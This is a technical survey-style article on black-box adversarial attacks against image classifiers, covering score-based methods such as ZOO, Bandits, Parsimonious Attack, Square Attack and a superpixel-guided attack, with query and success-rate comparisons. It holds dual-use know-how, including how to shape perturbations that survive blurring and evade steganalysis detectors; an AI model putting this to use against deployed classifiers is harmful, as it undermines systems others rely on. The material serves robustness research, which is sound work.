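# Black-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers that use superpixels and confidence scores

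## What the attacker sees, and why regions save queries

An adversarial attack on an image classifier searches for a small change to an image that makes the classifier misclassify it. Researchers run such attacks mainly to measure robustness. If a strong attack fails within a stated limit, that is evidence that the classifier is robust. In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit images and read the classifier's answers but has no access to the network's weights. Many black-box attacks change a whole region of the image at once instead of a single pixel. Some take these regions from the image itself by dividing it into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels of similar colour.

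The classifier is a function f. Its input x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, the red, green and blue values of every pixel, so a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values. Its output is a list of confidence scores, one for each class, which add up to 1. The class with the highest score is the predicted class. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) use a photograph of a bagel as an example in *ZOO*, an early attack that needs only the scores. Inception-v3, a network that sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, gave the photograph 97.0% for "bagel", 1.15% for "guillotine" and 0.07% for "pretzel". An adversarial example is an image x + δ that the classifier gets wrong even though the perturbation δ is small. For the bagel, Chen and colleagues found a barely visible δ that made "grand piano" the top class, up from a score of 0.0006% on the clean photograph.

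### Four kinds of access

A gradient-based attack requires the whole model, weights included, because it computes derivatives of a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The simplest one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel value by the same small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, write it as

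x′ = x + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y)),

where y is the true class and ℓ the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this step many times and after each one pulls the image back to within the permitted distance of the original.

In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target's weights and may not be able to query the target. The attacker runs a gradient-based attack on a surrogate, a model that does the same task and to which the attacker has full access, and then submits the resulting image to the target. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, explains that this often works because images that mislead one network tend to mislead others, even those with a different design. The difficulty is finding a suitable surrogate. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, notes that success depends on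 how closely the surrogate resembles the target, especially in where the boundaries between classes lie.

The other two kinds of attack send queries, each of which submits one image to the target and gets one answer back. The answer contains the confidence scores in a score-based attack, but only the name of the winning class in a label-only attack. According to Dashtbani and colleagues, the best score-based attacks need dozens of queries per image, while label-only attacks need thousands. A score-based attack usually starts from the clean image and looks for a misclassified image within a fixed distance of it. A label-only attack usually starts from an image altered so heavily that the classifier already gets it wrong, then works back towards the original. Papers on score-based attacks therefore tend to report how often the attack succeeds, while papers on label-only attacks tend to report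 how small the perturbation became.

Real services often fall between these two. Suya and colleagues point out that most commercial interfaces return scores for only a few top classes. Clarifai's models, for instance, return at most 200, and Google Cloud Vision usually lists the top ten labels, according to *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022). *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) had already defined a "partial-information" setting alongside the query-limited and label-only settings, but Suya and colleagues found only one attack in their survey designed explicitly for top-k scores. The missing scores matter more when the attacker wants a specific wrong class. To cause any misclassification, an attacker needs the scores of the true class and its nearest rival, and a top-ten list normally contains both until the attack is over. But an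 attacker who wants a picture of a bagel classified as "grand piano" gets no signal until that label enters the list.

### The problem to solve

Most score-based attacks steer by some form of the margin loss, the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class:

M(x + δ) = f_y(x + δ) − max f_k(x + δ), with the maximum over all classes k ≠ y.

For the clean bagel, M is 0.970 − 0.0115 = 0.9585. Once M falls below zero, another class has overtaken the true one and the attack has succeeded. The attacker tries to minimise M over δ while keeping the norm of δ within a limit ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1, so that x + δ is still an image. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, add a query budget n as a third constraint and describe the standard procedure as a loop. The attacker proposes a candidate inside the permitted neighbourhood, queries it, and keeps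 it only if M has fallen, stopping when M is negative or the budget has run out.

This is the untargeted version, in which any error will do. In the targeted version the attacker picks a wrong class t in advance and minimises

M_t(x + δ) = max f_k(x + δ) − f_t(x + δ), with the maximum over all classes k ≠ t,

which turns negative only when t itself comes out on top. That is much harder. For the bagel and the grand piano, M_t starts at almost exactly 0.97, and the attacker has to raise one particular score out of a thousand. Chen and colleagues ended with "grand piano" at just over 0.6% and "bagel" at about 0.6%, so success here means a narrow first place among a thousand low scores and not a confident mistake.

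Papers use different versions of these formulas, which can confuse readers who compare them. Some flip the sign and maximise, while others minimise only the true class's score. Chen and colleagues take logarithms of the scores first, because a well-trained network often gives one class a score so dominant that it would mask changes in the others. The attack succeeds under the same condition in each case, though the search may take a different path.

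### Four ways to measure a perturbation

The limit ε means nothing until one says which norm it applies to. Four are in use. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L0 norm is the number of changed values. (L0 is not a norm in the strict mathematical sense, but everyone calls it one.)

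Raising every value in a 10 × 10 patch of a 299 × 299 colour image by 8/255, or about 0.0314, changes 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 values. This perturbation has L∞ = 0.0314, L2 = √300 × 0.0314 = 0.543, L1 = 300 × 0.0314 = 9.41 and L0 = 300. The table compares it with two other perturbations of the same image.

| Perturbation | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 patch, every value changed by 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.543 | 9.41 | 300 |
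| Whole image, every value changed by 8/255 | 0.031 | 16.2 | 8,414 | 268,203 |
| One pixel turned from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 | 3 |

By L∞, the patch and the whole image are equally small, and the single pixel is 32 times larger than either. By L0, the single pixel is by far the smallest of the three. By L2, it is larger than the patch and much smaller than the whole image. None of these rankings is right in general; Chen and colleagues call the best measure of similarity between two images an open question. An attack limited in L∞ may therefore change every pixel, provided each change stays within the limit, while a sparse attack, limited in L0, may change a few pixels by any amount.

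Before comparing figures, one also needs to check two conventions. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the first three norms are 255 times larger, so a limit of L∞ ≤ 12 in one paper equals about 0.047 in another. Some authors compute the L0 norm by counting changed pixels instead of changed values, which gives 100 for the patch instead of 300.

### The price of working pixel by pixel

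An attacker who cannot compute derivatives inside the model can still measure them from outside. The recipe is to raise one pixel value by a tiny amount h and query, then lower it by h and query again, and divide the difference by 2h:

gᵢ ≈ [M(x + h·eᵢ) − M(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is an image of zeros with a single 1 in the i-th place. This is the two-sided finite difference, and Chen and colleagues built ZOO on it, with h = 0.0001. The result is accurate, but it covers one value out of 268,203. The whole gradient takes 2 × 268,203 = 536,406 queries. At 20 milliseconds a query, sent one after another, that is about three hours, and it buys a single step of an attack that may need hundreds. A one-sided difference reuses the score of the unchanged image and needs 268,204 queries, as Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, work out, which halves the bill without changing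 its order of magnitude.

ZOO is now of historical interest, but its results show how far brute force could go in 2017. At each step, Chen and colleagues estimated the derivatives of only 128 values, rather than the full gradient, and changed only those values. They searched for a coarse noise image of 32 × 32 pixels, which they enlarged to full size by interpolation. The limit of 1,500 steps allowed up to 192,000 derivatives, or 384,000 queries, per image. The attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet images. The gradient-based attack it was modelled on succeeded on all of them with less noise, an average L2 norm of 0.37 compared with ZOO's 1.20.

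Two findings by Ilyas and colleagues explain why later attacks could use far fewer queries. The first is that an attack can succeed with a poor estimate of the gradient. They kept the true gradient's sign for a random 20% of the values, set the other signs at random, and took one FGSM step with a limit of 0.05. More than 60% of the images were then misclassified, even though only about 60% of the signs were correct, compared with 50% by chance.

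Ilyas and colleagues also found that neighbouring pixels, which tend to have similar values, tend to have similar derivatives. When they averaged the gradient over square tiles of k × k pixels, the result pointed in broadly the same direction as the original gradient, even for large tiles, although it had only 1/k² as many unknowns.

### One change for a whole region

Suppose the attacker divides the 299 × 299 image into 100 regions and changes all values within a region by the same amount. The perturbation now has 100 unknowns instead of 268,203, and a two-sided difference for each takes 200 queries instead of 536,406, nearly 2,700 times fewer. If red, green and blue can change separately, there are 300 unknowns and 600 queries. With each pair of queries, one with a region's values raised and one with them lowered, the attacker measures the sum of all the derivatives in that region.

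That sum is also where the loss occurs. For small changes the margin loss behaves almost linearly, so an attacker who may move every value freely by up to ε can lower it by about ε · Σ|gᵢ|. An attacker who must move each region R as a block can lower it by only

ε · Σ_R |Σ_{i in R} gᵢ|,

which is never more and can be far less. Where the derivatives in a region agree in sign, nothing is lost. If half of them are +1 and half −1, they cancel, and the region is useless as a block although every value in it was useful singly. The case for regions stands or falls with how much cancels.

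In practice the restriction is usually worth it. Ilyas and colleagues ran their attack on Inception-v3 with and without the tiles, allowing at most 10,000 queries per image. Under an L∞ limit, the attack without tiles failed on 11.6% of images and averaged 1,781 queries when it succeeded. With tiles it failed on 4.6% and averaged 1,117. Under an L2 limit, tiles reduced the failure rate from 30.4% to 15.5%. The restricted search found more adversarial examples because the unrestricted search could explore only a small part of its larger space within 10,000 queries.

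A grid can also be too coarse. Chen and colleagues could not find a perturbation within a 32 × 32 grid that moved the bagel image to any other class. They then refined the grid during the attack, to 64 × 64 after 2,000 steps and 128 × 128 after 10,000, and reached the target class, "grand piano", at step 15,227. Without this gradual refinement the attack also failed, because the space was too large to search. Several region-based attacks likewise start with a coarse division and refine it later.

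Regions help even when the attacker doesn't estimate derivatives. In a random search such as Square Attack, which changes randomly placed squares, each query tests one proposed change, and the attacker keeps or drops it according to the score. Changing a single value by 8/255 hardly moves a large network's score, but changing a few thousand values together often moves it enough to give the attacker usable information.

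It remains to choose the regions. Squares are the easy choice, but a square laid over the edge of the bagel takes in both crust and tabletop, and there is no particular reason why the derivatives on the two sides should agree. Superpixels are meant to avoid this. A superpixel is a connected group of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Standard algorithms find them from the image alone, so drawing the regions costs no queries. One of the most popular, SLIC, places starting points at equal intervals and assigns each pixel to a point by a combined distance, which Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025), in *Superpixel Attack*, write as

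k = k_colour + α · k_space.

The weight α sets how much position counts relative to colour, and is usually 10. At α = 1,000, colour hardly matters and the superpixels become equal squares, so a grid of squares is an extreme setting of the same method. Ilyas and colleagues used square tiles, so their result supports using regions in general, but it doesn't show that superpixels work better than squares or that similar colour predicts similar derivatives.

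### Success, queries and size

Researchers usually judge a black-box attack by its success rate, the number of queries it makes and the size of its perturbation, according to the paper on *SPARC*, an attack that scores superpixels by hiding them (Ho, Nguyen and Le, 2026). An attacker can nearly always improve one of these at the expense of another. Raising the perturbation limit ε allows larger perturbations as well as all the earlier ones, so an error is easier to find. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the same attack succeeded on 27% of images at an L∞ limit of 1/255 and on all of them at 32/255. A larger query budget helps in a similar way, because a run of 10,000 queries can include the run of 5,000.

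Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) tested *STROKE*, an attack that paints thin rectangles onto the image, on ResNet-50 with different limits on queries and area. With 5,000 queries and a nominal 1% of the image's area, the attack succeeded on 90.0% of images. Doubling the queries raised that to 92.8%, and doubling the area instead raised it to 96.8%. A difference of a few points between two attacks can therefore come entirely from their limits. In *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Williams and Li (2023) observe that existing sparse attacks struggle to keep both the number of changed pixels and the strength of the changes low, and often need many queries.

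The average number of queries is the easiest of the three figures to misread, because studies count failures differently. Gupta and colleagues count each failed image as using the full budget. Their run with a 90.0% success rate averages 1,045 queries on that basis, but about 606 if failures are left out. Leaving failures out can make a more successful attack look worse. Ilyas and colleagues averaged over successes only, and their attack without tiles averaged 1,781 queries, compared with 1,735 for an older method that failed almost twice as often. The newer attack's average was higher because it included harder images that the older method had failed on. On the images the older method had solved, the newer attack averaged only 1,214 queries.

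Success rates are similarly ambiguous. Chen and colleagues, like Ho and colleagues, leave out images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. Oe and colleagues divide the number of images misclassified after the attack by the total number of images, so the classifier's ordinary mistakes count as successes.

All three figures also depend on the target, most of all on whether it has undergone adversarial training. In this method, developers generate adversarial examples while the network is learning and train it on them with their correct labels, to make it resist such changes. This is effective up to a point, but Dashtbani and colleagues note that it takes a lot of computation, lowers accuracy on clean images, and risks overfitting to the kind of adversarial example used in training. Fu and colleagues add that it often protects poorly against attacks the network was not trained on.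 A high success rate against an ordinary network is therefore weak evidence of how well the same attack would work against an adversarially trained one.

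## Square regions: Parsimonious Attack and Square Attack

Ilyas and colleagues used their square tiles to estimate a gradient, then moved the image a small step along it. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) keeps the squares but does not estimate a gradient. Its method, Parsimonious Attack, tries changes of the full size permitted by an L∞ limit and keeps those that help. It relies on an observation about which perturbations are worth trying.

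### Why the best perturbation lies at a corner

The argument starts from the near-linearity of the margin loss for small changes:

M(x + δ) ≈ M(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ,

where gᵢ is again the derivative for the i-th pixel value. The L∞ limit restricts each δᵢ separately to the range from −ε to +ε, so the attacker can choose every δᵢ without regard to the others. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is −ε, and where it is negative, +ε. Take two pixel values with derivatives 3 and −0.2 and a limit of 0.05. Changing them by −0.05 and +0.05 lowers M by 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.16. Moving the second value only half as far would lower M by 0.155, so even a value with little influence should move the whole distance.

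The permitted perturbations form a cube with one dimension for each pixel value, and the best one is at a corner. (Pixel values closer than ε to 0 or 1 are an exception because they must stop at the end of the scale.) FGSM reaches this corner in one step because it uses the derivatives.

Real networks are nonlinear, so the linear approximation may be poor at a distance of ε. Moon and colleagues therefore ran PGD to convergence on images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. Although PGD can stop anywhere inside the cube, most of the changes still ended up at −ε or +ε. They found similar results on ImageNet.

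An attacker who cannot compute derivatives now only has to choose whether each value goes up or down by ε. Let S be the set of values that go up. Finding the best perturbation then means finding the best S, with no step size or learning rate to tune. But a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 2^268,203 such sets.

### Parsimonious Attack: a search over blocks

Moon and colleagues begin with large blocks to make the search manageable. For Inception-v3, they build the noise at 256 × 256 pixels, divide it into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, and stretch the noise to the size of the image. Each colour channel has its own blocks, for a total of 8 × 8 × 3 = 192.

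At the start S is empty, so every value goes down by ε. In the insertion pass, the attack tries raising each block outside S on its own, with one query per block, and records how much the loss improves. It adds the block with the largest gain to S and repeats until no block improves the loss. A deletion pass then lowers blocks again wherever that helps, because a block that was useful early on may do harm once others have changed. The attack handles 64 blocks at a time to avoid making 192 queries before the first change.

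Adding a block to S puts the recorded gains of the other blocks slightly out of date. Measuring them all again would take many queries, so the attack sorts the blocks by recorded gain and measures only the top one again. If its new gain is still higher than the runner-up's recorded gain, the attack adds the block to S. Otherwise, it moves the block to its new place in the order and measures the runner-up again.

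This shortcut is certain to find the best block only if gains never grow as S grows, a property called submodularity, which neural networks are not guaranteed to have. Moon and colleagues give a counterexample with two pixel values, in which raising one improves the loss by 0.57 on its own but by 1.43 after the other is raised. The method is therefore a heuristic, though apparently a good one. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, insertion alone reached about the same loss as PGD, and adding deletion improved the loss slightly more.

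After each round, the attack splits every block into four smaller ones, which inherit its sign, and searches again. The smaller blocks recover some of the effect that cancelled out within the larger ones. The number of blocks rises from 192 to 768, then 3,072, then 12,288. Each block needs at least one query per round, so a budget of 10,000 queries cannot cover the round with 12,288 blocks, though most runs end long before then.

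Moon and colleagues tested Parsimonious Attack on 10,000 ImageNet images with Inception-v3, a perturbation limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image. It succeeded on 98.5% of the images and averaged 722 queries. In the same test, Bandits, the tiled attack by Ilyas and colleagues, succeeded on 94.9% and averaged 1,030. Tightening the perturbation limit to 0.01 reduced Parsimonious Attack's success rate to 81.3% and raised its average to 2,141 queries. Targeted attacks at the original perturbation limit succeeded on 99.9% of 1,000 images, but they were allowed 100,000 queries per image and averaged 7,485.

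### Square Attack: random squares

On a fixed grid, the best position for a block may straddle a grid line, and the attack can only approximate that position by splitting blocks into smaller ones. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) allows squares anywhere in the image and replaces the ranking of blocks with random search, a technique from the 1960s. Its L∞ version works as follows.

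1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe, choose +ε or −ε at random in each of the three colour channels. Query the striped image, and stop if the classifier gets it wrong.
2. Take the current side length h from a fixed schedule and choose a random position for a square of h × h pixels.
3. Choose one sign at random for each colour channel, and set the noise throughout the square to +ε or −ε accordingly. The new values replace whatever noise was there.
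4. Clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, query the image and compute M.
5. Keep the square if M is lower than before and discard it otherwise. Return to step 2 unless M is negative or the budget has run out.

Each proposal uses one query, and the perturbation is always at a corner of the cube, except where pixel values are clipped. With three channels, a square can have one of eight colours.

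The schedule starts with squares that cover 5% of the image, which makes them 67 pixels wide on a 299 × 299 image. The attack halves the area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps, reducing the width to 47, 33, 24, 17, 12, 8, 6 and 4 pixels. Like Parsimonious Attack, it settles the coarse pattern before the details, but it changes size at fixed steps instead of finishing one size before starting the next. The initial percentage is the only setting the user has to choose, and performance is not very sensitive to it. On ResNet-50, every value that Andriushchenko and colleagues tried between 1.25% and 40% gave an average below 140 queries.

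For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replace the targeted margin loss M_t with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the target class's score, which takes all the classes into account at once. With M_t, the target class's strongest competitor keeps changing, and they suspect that squares aimed at one competitor then undo the progress of squares aimed at another. With the cross-entropy loss and a budget of 100,000 queries, the attack reached the target class on all 1,000 test images for Inception-v3 and averaged 4,584 queries.

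### Moving noise around under an L2 limit

An L∞ limit bounds the change to each pixel value separately, whereas an L2 limit requires the squared changes to add up to no more than ε². Once a perturbation has reached the L2 limit, it can grow in one place only by shrinking in another. The L2 version of Square Attack therefore picks two square windows at random, erases the noise in the second and uses the freed norm in the first.

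Suppose that in one colour channel, two non-overlapping windows hold noise with L2 norms of 0.3 and 0.4. Squared norms add, so if the attack removes the noise from the second window, the first can hold noise with a norm of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 without changing the norm of the whole perturbation. The attack scales the first window's old noise to norm 1, adds a new pattern of norm 1 with a random sign, and rescales the sum to norm 0.5. Clipping pixel values to [0, 1] can leave the perturbation below the norm limit, and the next step uses the remainder.

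The new pattern has two peaks of opposite sign and fades with distance from them. This design is based on the observation that successful L2 perturbations tend to change a few places strongly and the rest slightly. The starting noise is a 5 × 5 grid of these patterns.

On ResNet-50 with a limit of 5, the attack needed an average of 616 queries with the two-peaked pattern and 650 with a single peak. Giving each value in the pattern its own random sign raised the average to 1,050 and the failure rate from 0.7% to 3.3%. Changing the starting perturbation had less effect, with averages between 616 and 696 queries for the four kinds that Andriushchenko and colleagues compared.

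### The argument for squares

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 begins by sliding small filters across the image. A filter is a grid of s × s weights, and its output at each position is the weighted sum of the pixel values beneath it. An attacker who may change each value by ε can move that output furthest by changing all s² values. Given a fixed number of pixels to change, it therefore makes sense to choose a shape that contains as many complete s × s fields as possible. A rectangle of a × b pixels contains

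(a − s + 1)(b − s + 1)

of them, provided neither side is shorter than s. With 36 pixels and 3 × 3 filters, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 fields, a 4 × 9 rectangle 14 and a 3 × 12 rectangle 10, while a 2 × 18 strip contains none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the best shape is always a square, or as close to one as the number of pixels allows.

This argument is weaker than it looks because it compares the largest possible changes in the output, which occur only if each pixel value moves in the direction given by its own weight. A square of a single colour cannot do that for a filter with both positive and negative weights. If the weights add up to zero, as in a simple edge detector, the filter does not respond inside the square. The argument also applies only to the first layer of the network.

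One sign should apply to a whole square because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives, as Ilyas and colleagues found. If all the derivatives in an h × h square are equal, changes of the same sign have a combined effect proportional to h², whereas changes with random signs mostly cancel and leave an effect proportional to h. For a square 67 pixels wide, using the same sign makes the effect roughly 67 times larger.

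Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices by changing them one at a time, on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and a limit of 0.05. Every variant in the table started from vertical stripes.

| Pixels changed in one step | Signs | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Independent for every value | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered at random | One per colour channel | 339 | 53 |
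| Square | Independent for every value | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour channel | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour channel | 73 | 11 |

All five variants had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the averages cover practically the same images. Chance is also unlikely to explain the differences, because the final version's average had a standard deviation of only 2 queries over ten runs. With one sign per channel, gathering scattered pixels into a square cut the average from 339 queries to 73. Replacing rectangles with squares lowered the average by only 20 queries, and some of that may be due to size, because the rectangles had random side lengths and matched the squares' area only on average. Keeping the pixels together evidently matters much more than forming an exact square, so regions of other shapes may also work.

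Results on transformers also suggest that filters are not the whole explanation. ViT-B/16 cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels instead of sliding small filters over it. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) reports that Square Attack succeeded on 99.9% of images with an average of 204 queries on ViT-B/16, compared with 99.6% and 221 queries on Inception-v3. However, the median was higher on the transformer, at 102 queries compared with 31. Krone and colleagues attribute this to the attack's striped starting pattern, which Andriushchenko and colleagues had chosen because convolutional networks are sensitive to it.

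### Query counts, and an average that misleads

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with earlier score-based attacks on ImageNet, again allowing 10,000 queries per image. These included SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the derivatives and refines its regions as it runs, and SimBA-DCT, which adds one wave pattern at a time. The table gives the results for Inception-v3, with averages and medians over successful attacks only.

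| Limit | Attack | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ ≤ 0.05 | Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
| L∞ ≤ 0.05 | Parsimonious Attack | 1.5% | 722 | 237 |
| L∞ ≤ 0.05 | SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| L∞ ≤ 0.05 | Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| L2 ≤ 5 | Bandits | 9.8% | 1,486 | 660 |
| L2 ≤ 5 | SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 564 |
| L2 ≤ 5 | Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 385 |

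Later tests support the L∞ result. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, measured a failure rate of 0.5% and an average of 217 queries, close to what Krone and colleagues found four years later. In the original test on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

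In the L2 tests, Square Attack averages 1,100 queries and SimBA-DCT 651, but the two averages cover different sets of images. SimBA-DCT fails on more than a third of the images, so Square Attack's average includes many difficult ones that SimBA-DCT's leaves out, as in the tests by Ilyas and colleagues. When Andriushchenko and colleagues counted only the images on which Bandits, SimBA-DCT and Square Attack all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT 647.

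SimBA-DCT's average barely changed, which suggests that the shared images are nearly all of those it solved, or about 64.5% of the total. Square Attack solved 92.9%. If it averaged 352 queries on the shared images and 1,100 overall, it must have averaged about 2,800 on the remaining 28.4%, which are the difficult images.

A one-pixel experiment in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) shows how averaging queries only over successes can favor a weaker attack. On Inception-v3, a simple random search succeeded on 4.3% of images and averaged 31.8 queries over its successes, while a rival method succeeded on 7.5% and averaged 1,131. By these averages, the random search is about 35 times as efficient. If each failure is counted as the full 10,000 queries, the rival method is slightly more efficient, with an average of 9,325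 queries against 9,571 for the random search.

Both corrections have drawbacks. Restricting the comparison to shared images makes it depend on the weakest attack in the group and leaves out the difficult images, which matter most for measuring robustness. Moon and colleagues had already used a form of this correction, reporting a second average over the images that the weakest attack in their test could solve. Counting each failure as the full query budget keeps every image, but the result depends heavily on the budget. For the L2 attacks above, this method gives about 1,730 queries for Square Attack, 2,320 for Bandits and 3,970 for SimBA-DCT.

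Plotting the success rate against the number of queries avoids both problems. Krone and colleagues' plot for Inception-v3 shows that Square Attack has a higher success rate than their own method, RIBA, on small query budgets but does worse on difficult images. On the hardest 5% of images for each attack, Square Attack averaged 2,779 queries and RIBA 2,069.

### Noise over the whole picture

The low query counts depend on a perturbation that is very large by any measure except L∞. The initial stripes alter every pixel value before the attack adds any squares. Without clipping, a limit of 0.05 on a 299 × 299 colour image gives an L2 norm of 25.9, about five times the limit in the L2 tests. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that the noise is visible at this limit, as it is for the other attacks they tested. At 4/255, less than a third of the usual limit, the noise was imperceptible in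 their examples, but the attack failed on 5.4% of images for Inception-v3 and averaged 1,013 queries, compared with 197 at 0.05.

The attack also places squares without regard to the image's content, so a square is as likely to land on an empty tabletop as on the bagel.

Later work on Square Attack mostly changed other parts of the search. Wang placed several squares in each step, which raised the average number of queries on Inception-v3 from 218 with one square to 431 with sixteen. Two other schedules for shrinking the squares brought no clear gain. In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, a more elaborate optimiser adjusted the sizes and positions of 50 squares with fixed colours, and failed on 20.9% of images. The same optimiser failed on only 1.2% when it drew new random squares at every step, and its average of 227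 queries was close to Square Attack's. Drawing new squares seems to matter more than the method used to choose among them.

Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, trained two small neural networks to choose the size and colour of each square from the time elapsed and the recent success rate. The attack shrinks its squares more slowly while large ones still help, and it picks black and white more often than the other six colours. They tested it on 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers built to resist attack. With 500 queries, it lowered accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points more than the better of two hand-designed schedules, but with 5,000 queries the advantage was 0.4 points.

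In one of their comparisons, on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 500 queries, Square Attack's original ImageNet schedule left accuracy at 59.8%. The schedule from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for measuring robustness, starts with squares that cover 80% of the image and left accuracy at 54.6%. The learned version reached 52.5%. When Square Attack is used as a test, a schedule that works well on ordinary networks can thus make a defended network look about five points more robust than AutoAttack's schedule does.

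Yatsura and colleagues kept the square regions and their uniformly random positions. Oe and colleagues later replaced the squares with superpixels, but the first attack to derive its regions from the image came before theirs and combined superpixels with gradients.

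## Superpixels with gradients: the attack of Dong and colleagues

Parsimonious Attack and Square Attack change whole regions to save queries. An attacker with full access to the model does not need to do this, because one backward pass gives the derivatives for all pixel values. In *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2020) still used superpixels in a gradient-based attack, so that the perturbation would survive attempts to clean the image and escape detectors that look for tampering.

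The attack applies the same change to every pixel within a superpixel, and it perturbs only the salient part of the image, usually the main object. In the photograph of the bagel, one patch of crust might become slightly lighter and the next slightly darker, while the tabletop stays the same.

### Why the noise should be smooth

An ordinary gradient-based attack changes each pixel value according to that value's own derivative, which makes the noise much grainier than the photograph. Dong and colleagues argue that this graininess is a weakness. Image processing that blends neighbouring pixels destroys much of the noise, and steganalysis, the detection of data hidden in files, can reveal it.

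Suppose a defender replaces every pixel value with the average over a 5 × 5 pixel window before classifying the image. If the noise adds +ε or −ε to each value independently, the 25 changes in a window mostly cancel, and their average typically has a magnitude of about ε/5. If the noise is constant within each superpixel, the 25 changes in a window that lies inside one superpixel are equal, and their average still has magnitude ε.

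The argument about detection is similar. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) describes a detector that filters out most of the image's content, then measures how the remaining values depend on their neighbours. It summarises this dependence in 686 statistics, or 34,671 in a larger version. Take two neighbouring pixels with values of 120 and 121 on the scale from 0 to 255. Changes of +8 and −8 turn them into 128 and 113, so the difference between them goes from 1 to −15. If both belong to the same superpixel and rise by 8, they become 128 and 129, and the difference is still 1.

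Except where pixel values are clipped, the attack doesn't change the differences between pixels within a superpixel. It can therefore be detected only from differences across superpixel boundaries. With superpixels about 30 pixels wide, roughly one in 30 pairs of horizontal neighbours crosses a boundary, and many of those pairs lie along an edge in the picture, where the values differ anyway.

Others argued for smooth noise at about the same time. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that anyone who assumes natural images are locally smooth can magnify an attacked image in a way that exposes the noise pattern, and proposes perturbations that follow the smoothness of the input. In *Regional Homogeneity*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2019) fooled several defended models with a single perturbation for all images, and suggest that such models are less robust to noise that is uniform over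 regions. *SmoothFool* (Dabouei, 2020) reports that slightly changing the local statistics of a perturbation was enough to defeat leading defences, and that smooth perturbations transfer better between classifiers.

Of these findings, only the argument from steganalysis favours superpixels over squares, because the side of a square may run across a clear sky or a plain wall, where even a small jump in pixel values is unusual. By contrast, Li and colleagues used the same perturbation for every image, so its regions could not follow the edges in any particular one. Blurring leaves the inside of a square as intact as the inside of a superpixel of the same width.

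### One derivative for each superpixel

The attack first divides the image with SLIC and merges similar adjacent superpixels. It stores the noise as a list n with one entry for each superpixel. Each step then works as follows, according to slides by 이 (Lee) on *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack*.

1. Copy every entry of n to all the pixels of its superpixel, which produces a noise image of full size.
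2. Set the noise to zero outside the salient area and scale the rest to the permitted size.
3. Add the noise to the original image and compute the classifier's loss.
4. Compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry of n, and change n so as to raise the loss.

The derivative in the last step follows from the chain rule. Leaving aside the scaling, it is

∂ℓ/∂nₖ = Σ gᵢ, with the sum over all i in superpixel k that lie in the salient area,

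where gᵢ is here the derivative of the loss ℓ for the i-th pixel value. In other words, the attack adds up the pixel derivatives within each superpixel. A score-based attacker measures the same kind of sum from outside when raising and lowering a whole region.

Dong and colleagues also tried a simpler design, which computes the ordinary gradient and gives each superpixel the average or the maximum of its pixels' derivatives. They report that neither worked well. The maximum can have the wrong sign. If nine pixels in a superpixel have a derivative of −1 and the tenth has +2, the sum is −7, so raising the whole superpixel lowers the loss, but the maximum of +2 implies that it would increase the loss.

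The average always has the same sign as the sum, but it ignores the superpixel's size. Suppose one superpixel has 400 pixels with derivatives of 0.1 and another has 10 pixels with derivatives of 0.5. The sums are 40 and 5, so a small change to the large superpixel has eight times the effect of an equal change to the small one. The averages, however, make the small superpixel look five times as important. An attack that used only the sign of each derivative, as FGSM does, would take the same step with sums or averages. The poor result for averages therefore suggests that the updates also depend on how large the derivatives are.

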